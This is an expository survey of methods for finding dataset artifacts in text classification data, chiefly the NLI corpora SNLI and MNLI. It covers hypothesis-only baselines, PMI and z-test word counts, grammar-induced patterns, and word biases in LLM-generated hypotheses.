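# Finding unknown dataset artifacts with label statistics, attribution scores and influence functions

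## Dataset artifacts, shortcuts and what counts as finding one

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review. Developers train it on labeled examples, and training favors any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns that exist only because of how the dataset was built. Researchers call the latter dataset artifacts. A classifier that relies on them can score well on test data from the same source but fail on text from elsewhere.

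Much of the research on artifacts concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). Suppose the premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock. This entails that at least three people are on the dock, leaves open whether she sells the sticks to support her family, and contradicts the claim that she takes no money for them. The label depends on both sentences, so nobody should be able to work it out from the hypothesis alone.

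A classifier often can on the two largest early datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced SNLI, the Stanford corpus of 570,152 pairs, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed about 2,500 crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) gave workers much the same task for MNLI, introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its 433,000 pairs have premises from ten genres, including government reports, telephone calls and fiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set draws on those five and the "mismatched" test set on the rest. Both corpora have stayed in use, and *Lost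 in Inference* (2024) used them to evaluate large language models.

In 2018 two groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used a simple classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label, and 53.9% (matched) and 52.3% (mismatched) on MNLI, compared with about 35%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network, which scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI, and beat the most-common-label score on six of the ten NLI datasets tested. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later, larger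 model reached 61.7% on MNLI. Such classifiers are still used, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026), to decide which SNLI examples should count for less in training.

Gururangan and colleagues attribute the leak to the crowd workers' habits. Someone who has to write three sentences quickly will negate the caption to contradict it, replace "dog" with "animal" to write a sentence that follows from it, and add a purpose to write one that is merely possible. Workers may have learned the last two habits from the SNLI instructions. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the worked examples had "animals outdoors" as the true caption and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the possible one.

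A hypothesis-only score shows that the hypotheses hold information about the label, but not which words or patterns hold it. Poliak and colleagues needed a separate analysis of individual words to find those. Some of that information is legitimate. For example, an animal is a more general thing than a dog. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing the easily guessed examples would also remove some genuine inference.

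### Training data against the ideal task

To call a pattern an artifact is to compare the data with something better. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, make the comparison explicit. Take any property of an input that one can test for, such as the presence of a word, and write it as a function $f$, with $f(x)=1$ if the input $x$ has the property and $f(x)=0$ if it doesn't. Such a property is a *feature*. It can be as small as a comma or as abstract as "every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise." Let $D$ be the distribution that the training examples come from and $D^*$ the distribution for the task one would actually like the model to learn. The feature is an *artifact* if it correlates with the label $y$ in $D$ but not in $D^*$. In terms of probabilities:

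$$P_D(y \mid f(x)=1) \neq P_D(y), \qquad P_{D^*}(y \mid f(x)=1) = P_{D^*}(y)$$

Anyone with the dataset can check the left half, but the right half is harder because $D^*$ is hypothetical. In its place, Pezeshkpour and colleagues imagine a careful sample of the inputs the model will receive in practice, labeled by well-trained experts.

People disagree about what the ideal task is, and the choice affects which features count as artifacts. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. By that standard "amazing" is an artifact in film reviews, since a competent reader knows that it can appear in sarcasm or after "not." By the expert-annotator standard it probably isn't one, because people who love a film do write "amazing" more often, and perfect annotators labeling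 real reviews would produce the same correlation. Gardner and colleagues grant that the word is useful to someone who only wants reviews sorted accurately, but they object to treating the resulting score as evidence that a machine understands how people express sentiment. For NLI the two standards mostly agree, because hardly anyone thinks that the word "cat" in a hypothesis should indicate contradiction.

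Film reviews also provide a case in between. The *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, which researchers call IMDB, has 50,000 labeled reviews, split evenly between training and testing, with no film in both halves. The labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings. Reviews rated 4 or less out of 10 are negative, those rated 7 or more are positive, and the labeled data exclude the rest. Some reviewers also type their rating into the text, so a string such as "8/10" reveals the label. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count this as an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from prose, but someone who only wants to sort a website's reviews might find the rating useful.

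### Correlation, reliance and failure in ideal data

Discussions of artifacts often conflate three claims: that a feature correlates with a label in the training data, that a particular trained model relies on the feature when it predicts, and that the correlation would fail in ideal data. An artifact requires the first and third to be true. A *shortcut*, in the sense that matters for a deployed model, requires all three.

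The hypothesis-only results show how easily people infer from a correlation in the data that a model relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and examples that it got wrong ("hard"). The best of the three full models they tested, with both sentences as input, scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part, and they concluded that such models depend heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if the hard examples were harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts. As Elazar and colleagues stress, the hypothesis-only classifier is also a different model from the one being investigated, so its success is evidence only about the data.

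A better test changes the premise and leaves the hypothesis alone. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, picked SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labeled correctly, then rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same label as before. Their full model, a version of the language model RoBERTa, gave the new correct label between 76% and 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, and 42% of the time for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. These figures are rough because there were only 50 examples per change, but they are hard to reconcile with a model that ignores premises, however well the hypotheses alone predict the labels.

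Elazar and colleagues automated the idea. They replaced each premise with one drawn at random from the same dataset and counted how often a model dropped its verdict of entailment or contradiction, as it should when the two sentences have nothing to do with each other. Twelve models trained on MNLI did so between 47% and 82% of the time. On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset where part of the input also predicts the answer far too well, the corresponding range was 98% to almost 100%. So a strong correlation came with considerable reliance in one dataset and very little in the other. (The test has a blind spot of its own. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that merely checks for shared words would pass.)

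A model can also rely on a feature that correlates with the label without anything being wrong. The word "terrible" predicts a bad review, and a sentiment model uses it. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives it as an example of a genuine cue, one that should stay useful from one review dataset to the next.

### Why search without a hypothesis

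The direct way to show that a model relies on a shortcut is to suspect a particular feature and build a test in which it misleads. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models relied on word overlap. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge," and the two sentences share nearly all their words. Swapping the judge and the actor in the premise keeps the same words but removes the entailment. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support the rule "if the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, answer entailment," and 261 that contradict it.

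Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), covers that rule and two narrower ones, which apply when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. HANS has 10,000 template-generated sentence pairs for each rule, and the rule gives the right answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best. All four were almost always right on the pairs where the rule works, but they mostly scored under 10% on the rest, where random guessing would give 50%. BERT scored zero when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge."

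That is strong evidence of reliance on overlap, but HANS tests for overlap only because three people had already thought of it. It can't detect typed-in ratings or stray punctuation. The hypothesis-only baseline has the same limitation, since running one requires guessing that the label leaks through the hypothesis. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI in which two code words, one in each sentence, jointly determine the label. A classifier that sees both sentences can be perfect, but the code doesn't help a classifier that sees only one.

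Real data contain milder versions of this. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its SNLI accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples it had been missing. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying," the extra word was "camera," and the model correctly predicted contradiction, apparently because children in the training captions smile at cameras. Nobody would have thought to check for that pattern. A low hypothesis-only score, such as those *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports for its deliberately difficult dataset, therefore rules out shortcuts that use the hypothesis alone, but not those that also use part of the premise.

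Feng and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every necessary test, because a person who could would already have a rule-based system that solves the task. Reading through examples doesn't solve the problem either. Each pair with "nobody" in the hypothesis may have a correct label, and the skew in the labels shows only when someone looks at thousands of these pairs together.

### What the search methods can and cannot show

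The alternative is to have a procedure flag features and to check them afterward. A flagged feature that nobody has checked yet is a *candidate*. Three families of methods produce candidates, and two of them need a trained model.

That model is usually a fine-tuned one. BERT and similar models are first pretrained on large amounts of text without task labels. To fine-tune such a model, a developer adds a small output layer and continues training on labeled examples of the task, adjusting the numbers inside the model (its parameters) to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. A gradient gives, for each number that enters a calculation, the rate at which the result changes when that number changes slightly. One can also take the gradient of a prediction with respect to the input. The model turns each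 *token*, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, and the gradient with respect to those numbers measures how sensitive the prediction is to that token. This measure holds only for tiny changes, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a word.

Label statistics, unlike the attribution methods, need no model. They count how often each feature occurs with each label in the training set and flag pairs that occur together more often than chance would produce, using a score such as pointwise mutual information or a z-test. Feature attribution scores how much each token of an input contributes to the prediction, often using gradients, and a search for artifacts adds up these scores over many inputs. Instance attribution finds the training examples that contributed most to a prediction, for example with influence functions. A hybrid of the two attribution methods then marks the tokens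 that made those examples influential.

Label statistics measure how features correlate with labels. They cannot show that a model uses a feature, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues note, because they are calculated without a model. Both kinds of attribution give evidence about whether a model relies on a feature, but an attribution score only approximates what the model does and, as Feng and colleagues point out, will be wrong for some inputs.

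Label statistics, attribution scores and influence functions can't establish whether a correlation would fail in ideal data. "Amazing" could rank near the top on all three, and whether it is an artifact would still be open to dispute. Resolving that takes information from outside the dataset, either a decision about what the task is or a second dataset for comparison. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* uses a second dataset, looking for tokens that matter to a model on one dataset but not on the other. This comparison can miss artifacts that the datasets share. Workers on SNLI and MNLI followed nearly the same instructions, and negation is correlated with contradiction in both, so comparing the two would make that correlation look genuine.

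## Counting which words go with which labels

Researchers can find candidate artifacts in SNLI by counting how often each hypothesis word occurs under each label and sorting the words by how uneven their counts are. "Nobody" ranks near the top for contradiction, even if no one suspected it beforehand.

The procedure is to choose a unit to count, count it under each label, convert the counts into a score, correct for rarity, rank the units and read the top ones. Methods disagree mostly because they correct for rarity differently. A word that occurs only six times can easily appear with the same label every time by coincidence, while a slight imbalance between labels over 9,000 occurrences is rarely a coincidence, even though it looks less telling.

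### Choosing what to count

For SNLI, the words counted are usually those in the hypothesis. The workers wrote one hypothesis per label for every premise, so each premise word occurs about equally often with every label, and only hypothesis words can occur much more often with one label than with the others.

Small decisions about what counts as a word can hide an artifact or split it across several entries. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, kept capitalized and lowercase forms separate when they counted words in 133,629 SNLI pairs. Their list for contradiction has separate entries for "tv" (207 occurrences), "TV" (177) and "television" (124), which together would rank fourth. Gardner and colleagues removed punctuation and split the text at spaces, so their count can't reveal a stray comma and would garble a film rating such as "8/10." *Dissecting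 vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) counts only the main subject and main verb of each hypothesis, which shortens the list but misses words such as "no" and "outdoors."

The method also applies to features other than individual words. Gururangan and colleagues counted the words in each SNLI hypothesis and found that the median neutral hypothesis has 9, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. They also found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words that occur in their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

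### Pointwise mutual information

The most common score is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $w$ and a label $l$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,l)=\log\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}=\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

A PMI of zero means no association. With three equally common labels, $p(l)$ is always 1/3, so ranking words by PMI is the same as ranking them by $p(l\mid w)$, the share of the word's occurrences that have the label. The highest possible score is $\log 3$, or about 1.10 nats (using natural logarithms). Any word that occurs only once gets this score for its label, so an uncorrected PMI list begins with typos and rare names.

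People deal with this in different ways. Poliak and colleagues dropped words that occur fewer than five times and ordered the most skewed of the rest by frequency. Proebsting and Poliak kept words with $p(l\mid w)$ of at least 0.8 and also sorted them by frequency. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts before computing PMI, which hardly affects common words and pulls rare ones toward zero. These are some of the words that came out on top:

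| Label | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | some, yes, something, sometimes, various |
| Neutral | tall, first, sad, favorite | because, popular, many, most |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, no, tv, cat | never, no, nothing |

Someone still has to work out why each word is in the table. Negation and generalization explain many of them, as the previous section showed. "Least" comes from "at least," an easy way to make an exact number vaguer. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat" is probably there because many of the photographs show dogs. None of these words is common, though. Each of the five SNLI words for contradiction occurs in only 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradictions, so they can't account for much of a hypothesis-only accuracy of 67%. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the workers had many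 different habits.

It also helps to compare with a dataset that has little to find. Poliak and colleagues made the same count on the MPE dataset, where their hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most common label. The top words in MPE were spread much more evenly across the labels than the top words in SNLI.

### Weighting by frequency

Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by how often the word and the label occur together:

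$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l)=p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Using the raw count in place of $p(w,l)$ gives the same ranking. A rare word can no longer win, but a very common word with a slight lean can. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, regards this as a defect and replaces the count with its logarithm:

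$$\text{LF-LMI}(w,l)=\log \mathrm{count}(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

He compared the two scores on bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) in SNLI. The top bigram for contradiction under ordinary LMI is "in the," which occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions. Under the log-frequency version, it is "nobody is," which occurs 1,784 times, all in contradictions. Five of the top 15 bigrams under the log-frequency version contain an explicit negation, compared with one under ordinary LMI, and each of the 15 has at least 83% of its occurrences in contradictions.

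Román Jaimes calls "in the" noise, but 42% is far more than chance would produce over 33,127 occurrences. Treating it as noise may still be reasonable for his purpose, because he wanted a short list of strong cues so that he could write new examples to counteract them.

### A test that accounts for rarity

Gardner and colleagues replace the choice of cutoff with a significance test. Suppose a word occurs $n$ times and a fraction $\hat p$ of these occurrences have a given label. If the word had no connection with the label, the expected fraction would be $p_0$, which is 1/3 in SNLI. The z-statistic measures the gap in standard deviations:

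$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

A fixed cutoff on $z$ still lets through many accidents if the vocabulary is large. At the usual 1% level, 28,000 unrelated words would produce about 280 false alarms. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. For the 28,000 distinct words they found in SNLI, that gives 0.01/28,000, or about one in 2.8 million, and a word has to reach a $z$ of about 4.96. (Counting three labels per word as three separate tests would raise this only to about 5.2.)

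An invented example shows how far the scores can disagree. In a dataset with three equally common labels, word A occurs 6 times, always with one label, and word B occurs 9,000 times, 40% of them with one label. If B and that label were unrelated, the two would occur together about 3,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 45. They occur together 3,600 times, which is 13.4 standard deviations more than expected.

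| Score | Word A | Word B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 1.10 | 0.18 | A |
| PMI after adding 100 to each count | 0.04 | 0.18 | B |
| LMI, using raw counts | 6.6 | 656 | B |
| Log-frequency LMI | 1.97 | 1.49 | A |
| z-statistic | 3.5 | 13.4 | B |

PMI ranks A first, but only B passes the corrected z-test. Log-frequency LMI also ranks A first, though A wouldn't make Román Jaimes's list, where every bigram scores above 6.

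Even word A's $z$ of 3.5 overstates the evidence, because the z-statistic treats the count as normally distributed, which Gardner and colleagues note is safe only for large $n$. A $z$ of 3.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.0003, but the exact probability that six occurrences all have one particular label is $(1/3)^6$, or 0.0014, about five times as high. An exact binomial test is better for rare words and takes very little compute. With this test, a word that always occurs with one label needs 14 occurrences to pass the corrected threshold.

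The formula also understates the uncertainty for large counts, because it assumes that occurrences are independent, and in crowdsourced data they aren't. SNLI's workers wrote over 200 hypotheses each on average, so one person with a favorite phrase can supply many of a word's occurrences. Gardner and colleagues also count a word twice if it occurs twice in the same example. The extra uncertainty matters for words just above the threshold, but not for a word with a $z$ of 30.

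By this test, "in the" is one of SNLI's stronger cues for contradiction. Its $z$ is about 33, compared with about 29 for "is no," which occurs 524 times with a share of 94%. Gardner and colleagues found many more skewed words in SNLI than a PMI analysis would suggest. The words "for" and "to" scored highest for the neutral label, and "there" scored highest for entailment. Removing such function words before counting, a common step in text analysis, would hide these cues.

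### Coincidences in a large vocabulary

Most words in any collection of text are rare, so a ranking that doesn't correct for low counts fills up with words that occur with only one label by chance. Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels, and 28,000 words occur six times each with no real connection to the labels. The chance that all six occurrences of a given word share a label is 3 in 729, so about 115 of the words would occur with only one label.

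Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, give a general formula for two equally common classes. Let the text contain $D$ words in all, and let $V$ vocabulary words be uninformative, each making up at most a fraction $p$ of the text. Flag a word if the logarithm of its frequency in one class divided by its frequency in the other exceeds $\gamma$. The expected number of flagged words is then at least

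$$V\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a million words of text and 28,000 vocabulary words that occur about ten times each, at least 400 should be twice as frequent in one chosen class as in the other. The true figure is higher, since the variance in the proof works out at four times $\sigma^2$, which would give roughly 3,800. With a hundred occurrences each, the same calculation gives about seven.

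Kuleshov and colleagues study these coincidences because a classifier can learn them. If "definitely" happens to occur more often in positive reviews and "certainly" doesn't, swapping one for the other can change a prediction without changing the meaning. They assume that trained models pick up such words. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, does so by construction because it computes a weight for each word directly from the counts. A word that fails the z-test may therefore still affect a model, because the model learns from the coincidences in its training sample. Passing the test is evidence that new data from the same source would show the same skew.

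### Why more data does not help

Gardner and colleagues also offer a simple account of how a lasting skew arises. Imagine two labels and an ideal source of examples in which a certain word occurs equally often with both. A person draws an example from this source. If it contains the word and has label 0, the person discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. Of every 200 examples drawn with the word, 100 have label 1 and all of them survive. The other 100 have label 0, and $100(1-r)$ survive. Among the examples kept, the share with label 1 is

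$$p(y=1\mid x)=\frac{100}{100+100(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With no discarding, the share is 1/2, and it approaches 1 as $r$ approaches 1. Discarding one in five gives 56%. The share doesn't depend on the word's overall frequency. With three labels and discarding from two of them, the same reasoning gives $1/(3-2r)$, so word B's 40% corresponds to an $r$ of 0.25. Gardner and colleagues offer drawing and discarding as a rough model of what biased writing produces, not as a literal account of how people write hypotheses.

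The expected share, $1/(2-r)$, doesn't depend on $n$, so collecting more examples in the same way only shrinks the random variation around it. The variance is $(1-r)/((2-r)^2n)$; the published variance formula has an extra square, apparently by mistake. The expected z-statistic is $\sqrt{n}\,r/(2-r)$, which doubles when $n$ quadruples. A word with $r=0.2$ should cross the 4.96 threshold after about 2,000 occurrences, and one with $r=0.05$ after about 37,000. A larger dataset therefore has more detectable artifacts, even though it is no more biased than a small one.

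When Gardner and colleagues repeated their count on a random 24% of the SNLI training data, it flagged far fewer words. Counts of flagged words are therefore comparable only between datasets of similar size. When they tested a filtering method that keeps the examples that are ambiguous to a model, they compared the filtered set with a random sample of the same size. The filtered set had many fewer flagged words, so the filter had removed some of the skew as well as shrinking the dataset.

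The comparison in Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka's *JAMP* (2023) is harder to interpret because the samples differ in size. They built a Japanese inference dataset about time from templates, running the z-test as they went and changing templates and vocabulary when a word was skewed toward a label. In the finished training set, only one word exceeded the threshold, and only slightly, while a great many did in an existing English dataset. But their training set has 9,750 examples, and they sampled 100,000 from the English one. A word with the same skew and frequency would have a z-score about 3.2 times as high in the larger sample. The template changes may well have helped, but the difference in sample size would produce some of the contrast by itself.

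Reducing the skew requires a different way of collecting data. Adding more writers helps only where their habits differ, and people who read the same instructions tend to share some habits. Editing existing examples can also work. Gardner and colleagues show, under strong independence assumptions, that edits remove a word's correlation with the label if they change the label about half the time. In a set of hand-edited yes/no questions, a typical word went with a changed label 43% of the time, and nearly all words fell within the range expected by chance. In a set of edited film reviews, the label always changed, and the words were as skewed as before.

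### Counts on text written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to write training examples, so one model can replace thousands of human writers. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b) the same instructions as SNLI's workers, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. They checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama-2's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% for SNLI.

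The word counts are much more lopsided than SNLI's. This table uses the same number of pairs for each writer:

| Writer | Word | Label | Occurrences | Share with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | sleeping | Contradiction | 1,747 | 84% |
| GPT-4 | swimming | Contradiction | 16,281 | 92% |
| GPT-4 | outdoors | Entailment | 8,182 | 97% |
| Llama-2 | Someone | Neutral | 4,092 | 100% |
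| Mistral | There | Entailment | 16,707 | 99% |
| Mistral | The | Contradiction | 38,491 | 81% |

About a third of GPT-4's contradictions contain "swimming," assuming the word occurs at most once per hypothesis. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. "Sleeping," the most frequent giveaway word in the crowd workers' contradictions, appears in about 3% of them.

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, report that a BERT classifier given only the hypotheses was 96% accurate on those written by GPT-4, 91% on Llama-2's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on SNLI's, which crowd workers wrote. A naive Bayes classifier given only the ten most informative words exceeded 60% on each model's data but barely beat always guessing the most common label on SNLI. A short word list therefore accounts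 for much of the label information in the LLM-written hypotheses, but not in the crowd-written ones.

Some of the words seem to come from the instructions, which gave "The pets are sitting on a couch" as an example of a false caption. "The," "sitting" and "couch" are all among Mistral's giveaways for contradiction. A stop-word filter would delete "The," which occurs in up to 70% of Mistral's contradictions.

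The human and machine datasets also share artifacts. The classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on SNLI's own. Comparing a crowdsourced dataset with a generated one could therefore miss the artifacts they share, just as comparing SNLI with MNLI would miss negation. All three models are old, and newer ones may overuse different phrases. But the counting takes minutes, and anyone who generates training data can repeat it.

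### Whether models learn the weaker correlations

Gardner and colleagues also ran a small experiment on trained models, focusing on common words that are only weakly associated with a label. They used an ALBERT language model fine-tuned on SNLI and a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset.

Gardner and colleagues built two inputs for each word, one with the word as the entire premise and an empty hypothesis, and one the other way around. They averaged the probability that the model gave to the label in question. Then they took the words that occur at least 20 times, assigned each to the label for which its $z$ was highest, and compared the 50 highest-scoring words for each label with the 50 lowest-scoring. On SNLI, the average probability was higher for the high-scoring words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On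 RTE, the gap for entailment was 2.2 points. They think the gap is smaller there because RTE has about a hundredth as much data.

So the models did learn some of the skew. It is hard to tell how much this matters for ordinary inputs, because a one-word premise with no hypothesis is unlike anything in the training data. Gardner and colleagues chose such inputs because swapping words in real sentences produces nonsense, and they acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in context. Even a model that normally uses the whole premise might predict the label that usually accompanies a word when that word is its only input. The gaps are also averages over 50 words, so they don't show that any particular word on the list affects predictions.

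### What a hit means

Gardner and colleagues hold that in tests of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. If so, every word above the threshold is an artifact. But they make an exception in a second dataset, where the task is to decide whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. The pair "have" and "of" is extremely skewed toward the noun, and they say this is not an artifact, because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic English.

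Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows how strict the premise is. He considers reviews with three parts, such as "the pizza / turned out to be / delicious," where the sentiment depends only on the last two. "Pizza" will correlate with positive reviews if reviewers like pizza. "Delicious" will too, unless writers negate it exactly often enough to remove the correlation. For no part to carry information about sentiment, people would have to write "wasn't" as often as "was" in both good and bad reviews, and real text is never close to that balance. Ordinary writing therefore also produces a significant $z$, so a significant $z$ doesn't establish the annotator bias assumed in the discarding model.

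Eisenstein proposes asking, for each word, whether replacing it would change the correct label, which takes knowledge of the task to answer. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, so the correlation between "pizza" and the label is likely to fail elsewhere, for instance among reviewers who dislike pizza. Replacing "delicious" with "greasy" reverses the sentiment, and the correlation between "delicious" and the label would fail only if the word changed its meaning or people began to negate it much more often.

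Inference data is awkward for this approach because many of the words it flags do affect the correct label. Changing "nobody" to "somebody" may turn a contradiction into an entailment. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features are the more common kind in language tasks, and that training a model to ignore them would be a mistake. The model should use "nobody" together with the premise. When the method flags a word like this, the data would let a model ignore the premise, though the experiments with rewritten premises suggest that models often don't.

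Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that some correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader should assume they are unless the text says otherwise. They also show that balancing individual words doesn't remove every artifact. In their toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive reviews, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so every PMI and every $z$ relative to an even split is zero, but each two-word phrase still determines the label. A model that memorizes these phrases will be right on all four reviews but wrong on "not very good," which contains the positive phrase "very good."

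## Scoring phrases, sentence structures and concepts

Counting two-word phrases would find the artifact in Schwartz and Stanovsky's four toy reviews. But phrases don't capture word overlap between two sentences, which can involve any words. They also split up a template such as "my vote is eight," where the last word varies, and miss a mocking tone that every reviewer words differently. Counting each of these patterns requires a feature that covers all its variants.

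Features larger than a single word are harder to search. SNLI's 28,000 distinct words allow 784 million pairings of a premise word with a hypothesis word. If each pairing is a separate test, the corrected threshold rises from a $z$ of about 5 to about 6.7. A pair that always occurs with one label then needs 23 occurrences to pass an exact test, compared with 14 for a single word. Pairs are also rarer than words, so fewer of them occur often enough to pass. When a pattern covers hundreds of phrases, someone also has to name it and may get the name wrong.

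### Patterns from a grammar

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, used a grammar to group the variants. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols. One rule might turn a symbol into two other symbols, and another might turn one of those into the word "dog." Applying rules until only words remain produces a tree with the sentence along its bottom edge. In a probabilistic grammar each rule has a probability, the probability of a tree $t$ is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the probability of a sentence $x$ is the sum over all the trees that produce it:

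$$p(x)=\sum_{t:\,\mathrm{yield}(t)=x}p(t)$$

Friedman and colleagues used 96 symbols with no preset meaning and adjusted the rule probabilities to make the training sentences as likely as possible. They left the labels out of this step so that a symbol would mean the same thing under every label. Then they took the most likely tree for each sentence, collected every subtree that ends in words, and ranked the subtrees by mutual information with the label, which averages PMI over all the labels and over the feature's presence and absence. Finally, they grouped the top subtrees that share a root symbol and a majority label.

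For sentence pairs, Friedman and colleagues used a synchronous grammar, which builds both sentences from one tree. Each leaf is a pair, such as man/woman for a replaced word, or ∅/tall for a word found only in the second sentence. Computing time grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths multiplies it by 64. They had to drop the longest pairs, about 20% of SNLI.

In IMDB, one symbol produced ratings in many forms, including "4/10," "my grade: d," "1/2 from ****" and "my vote is eight." A search for strings like "8/10" would find only the first. Another symbol produced running times. Of the 1,412 training reviews that mention a running time, 77% are negative. In SUBJ, a dataset for telling subjective sentences from objective ones, phrases like "the film" were associated with the subjective label and phrases like "his wife" with the objective one. The subjective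 sentences came from film reviews and the objective ones from plot summaries, so a classifier can do well by recognizing the source.

The grammar finds word overlap only indirectly, because it has no single feature for two texts sharing most of their words. In QQP, a set of Quora question pairs labeled as paraphrases or not, most of the top features for paraphrases are matching words or phrases, such as how/how, and someone has to look at the list and recognize the overlap.

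To see whether models use these patterns, Friedman and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SNLI and QQP. They took the validation examples that contain a pattern and compared accuracy where the pattern's usual label is correct with accuracy where it isn't. These are some of the results for BERT:

| Pattern | Example | Training examples | Usual label | Accuracy, usual label correct | Accuracy, another label correct |
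|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite verb (SNLI) | standing/sitting | 695 | Contradiction, 92.6% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Opposite subject (SNLI) | man/woman | 1,235 | Contradiction, 91.1% | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| Added adjective (SNLI) | ∅/tall | 1,945 | Neutral, 72.1% | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| Definite article (SNLI) | a/the | 15,436 | Contradiction, 39.2% | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| Discussion topic (QQP) | world war/world war | 2,179 | Paraphrase, 82.9% | 98.4% | 56.9% |
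| Deleted word (QQP) | in/∅ | 21,299 | Not a paraphrase, 61.6% | 85.4% | 86.8% |

BERT was less accurate on the exceptions for every pattern tested except deleted words in QQP, or 17 of the 18. The extreme figures are rough, because at the training set's rates the validation sample would contain only about a dozen exceptions for opposite verbs. The comparison also has the same weakness as comparing the easy and hard halves of SNLI, since the exceptions may be harder for other reasons.

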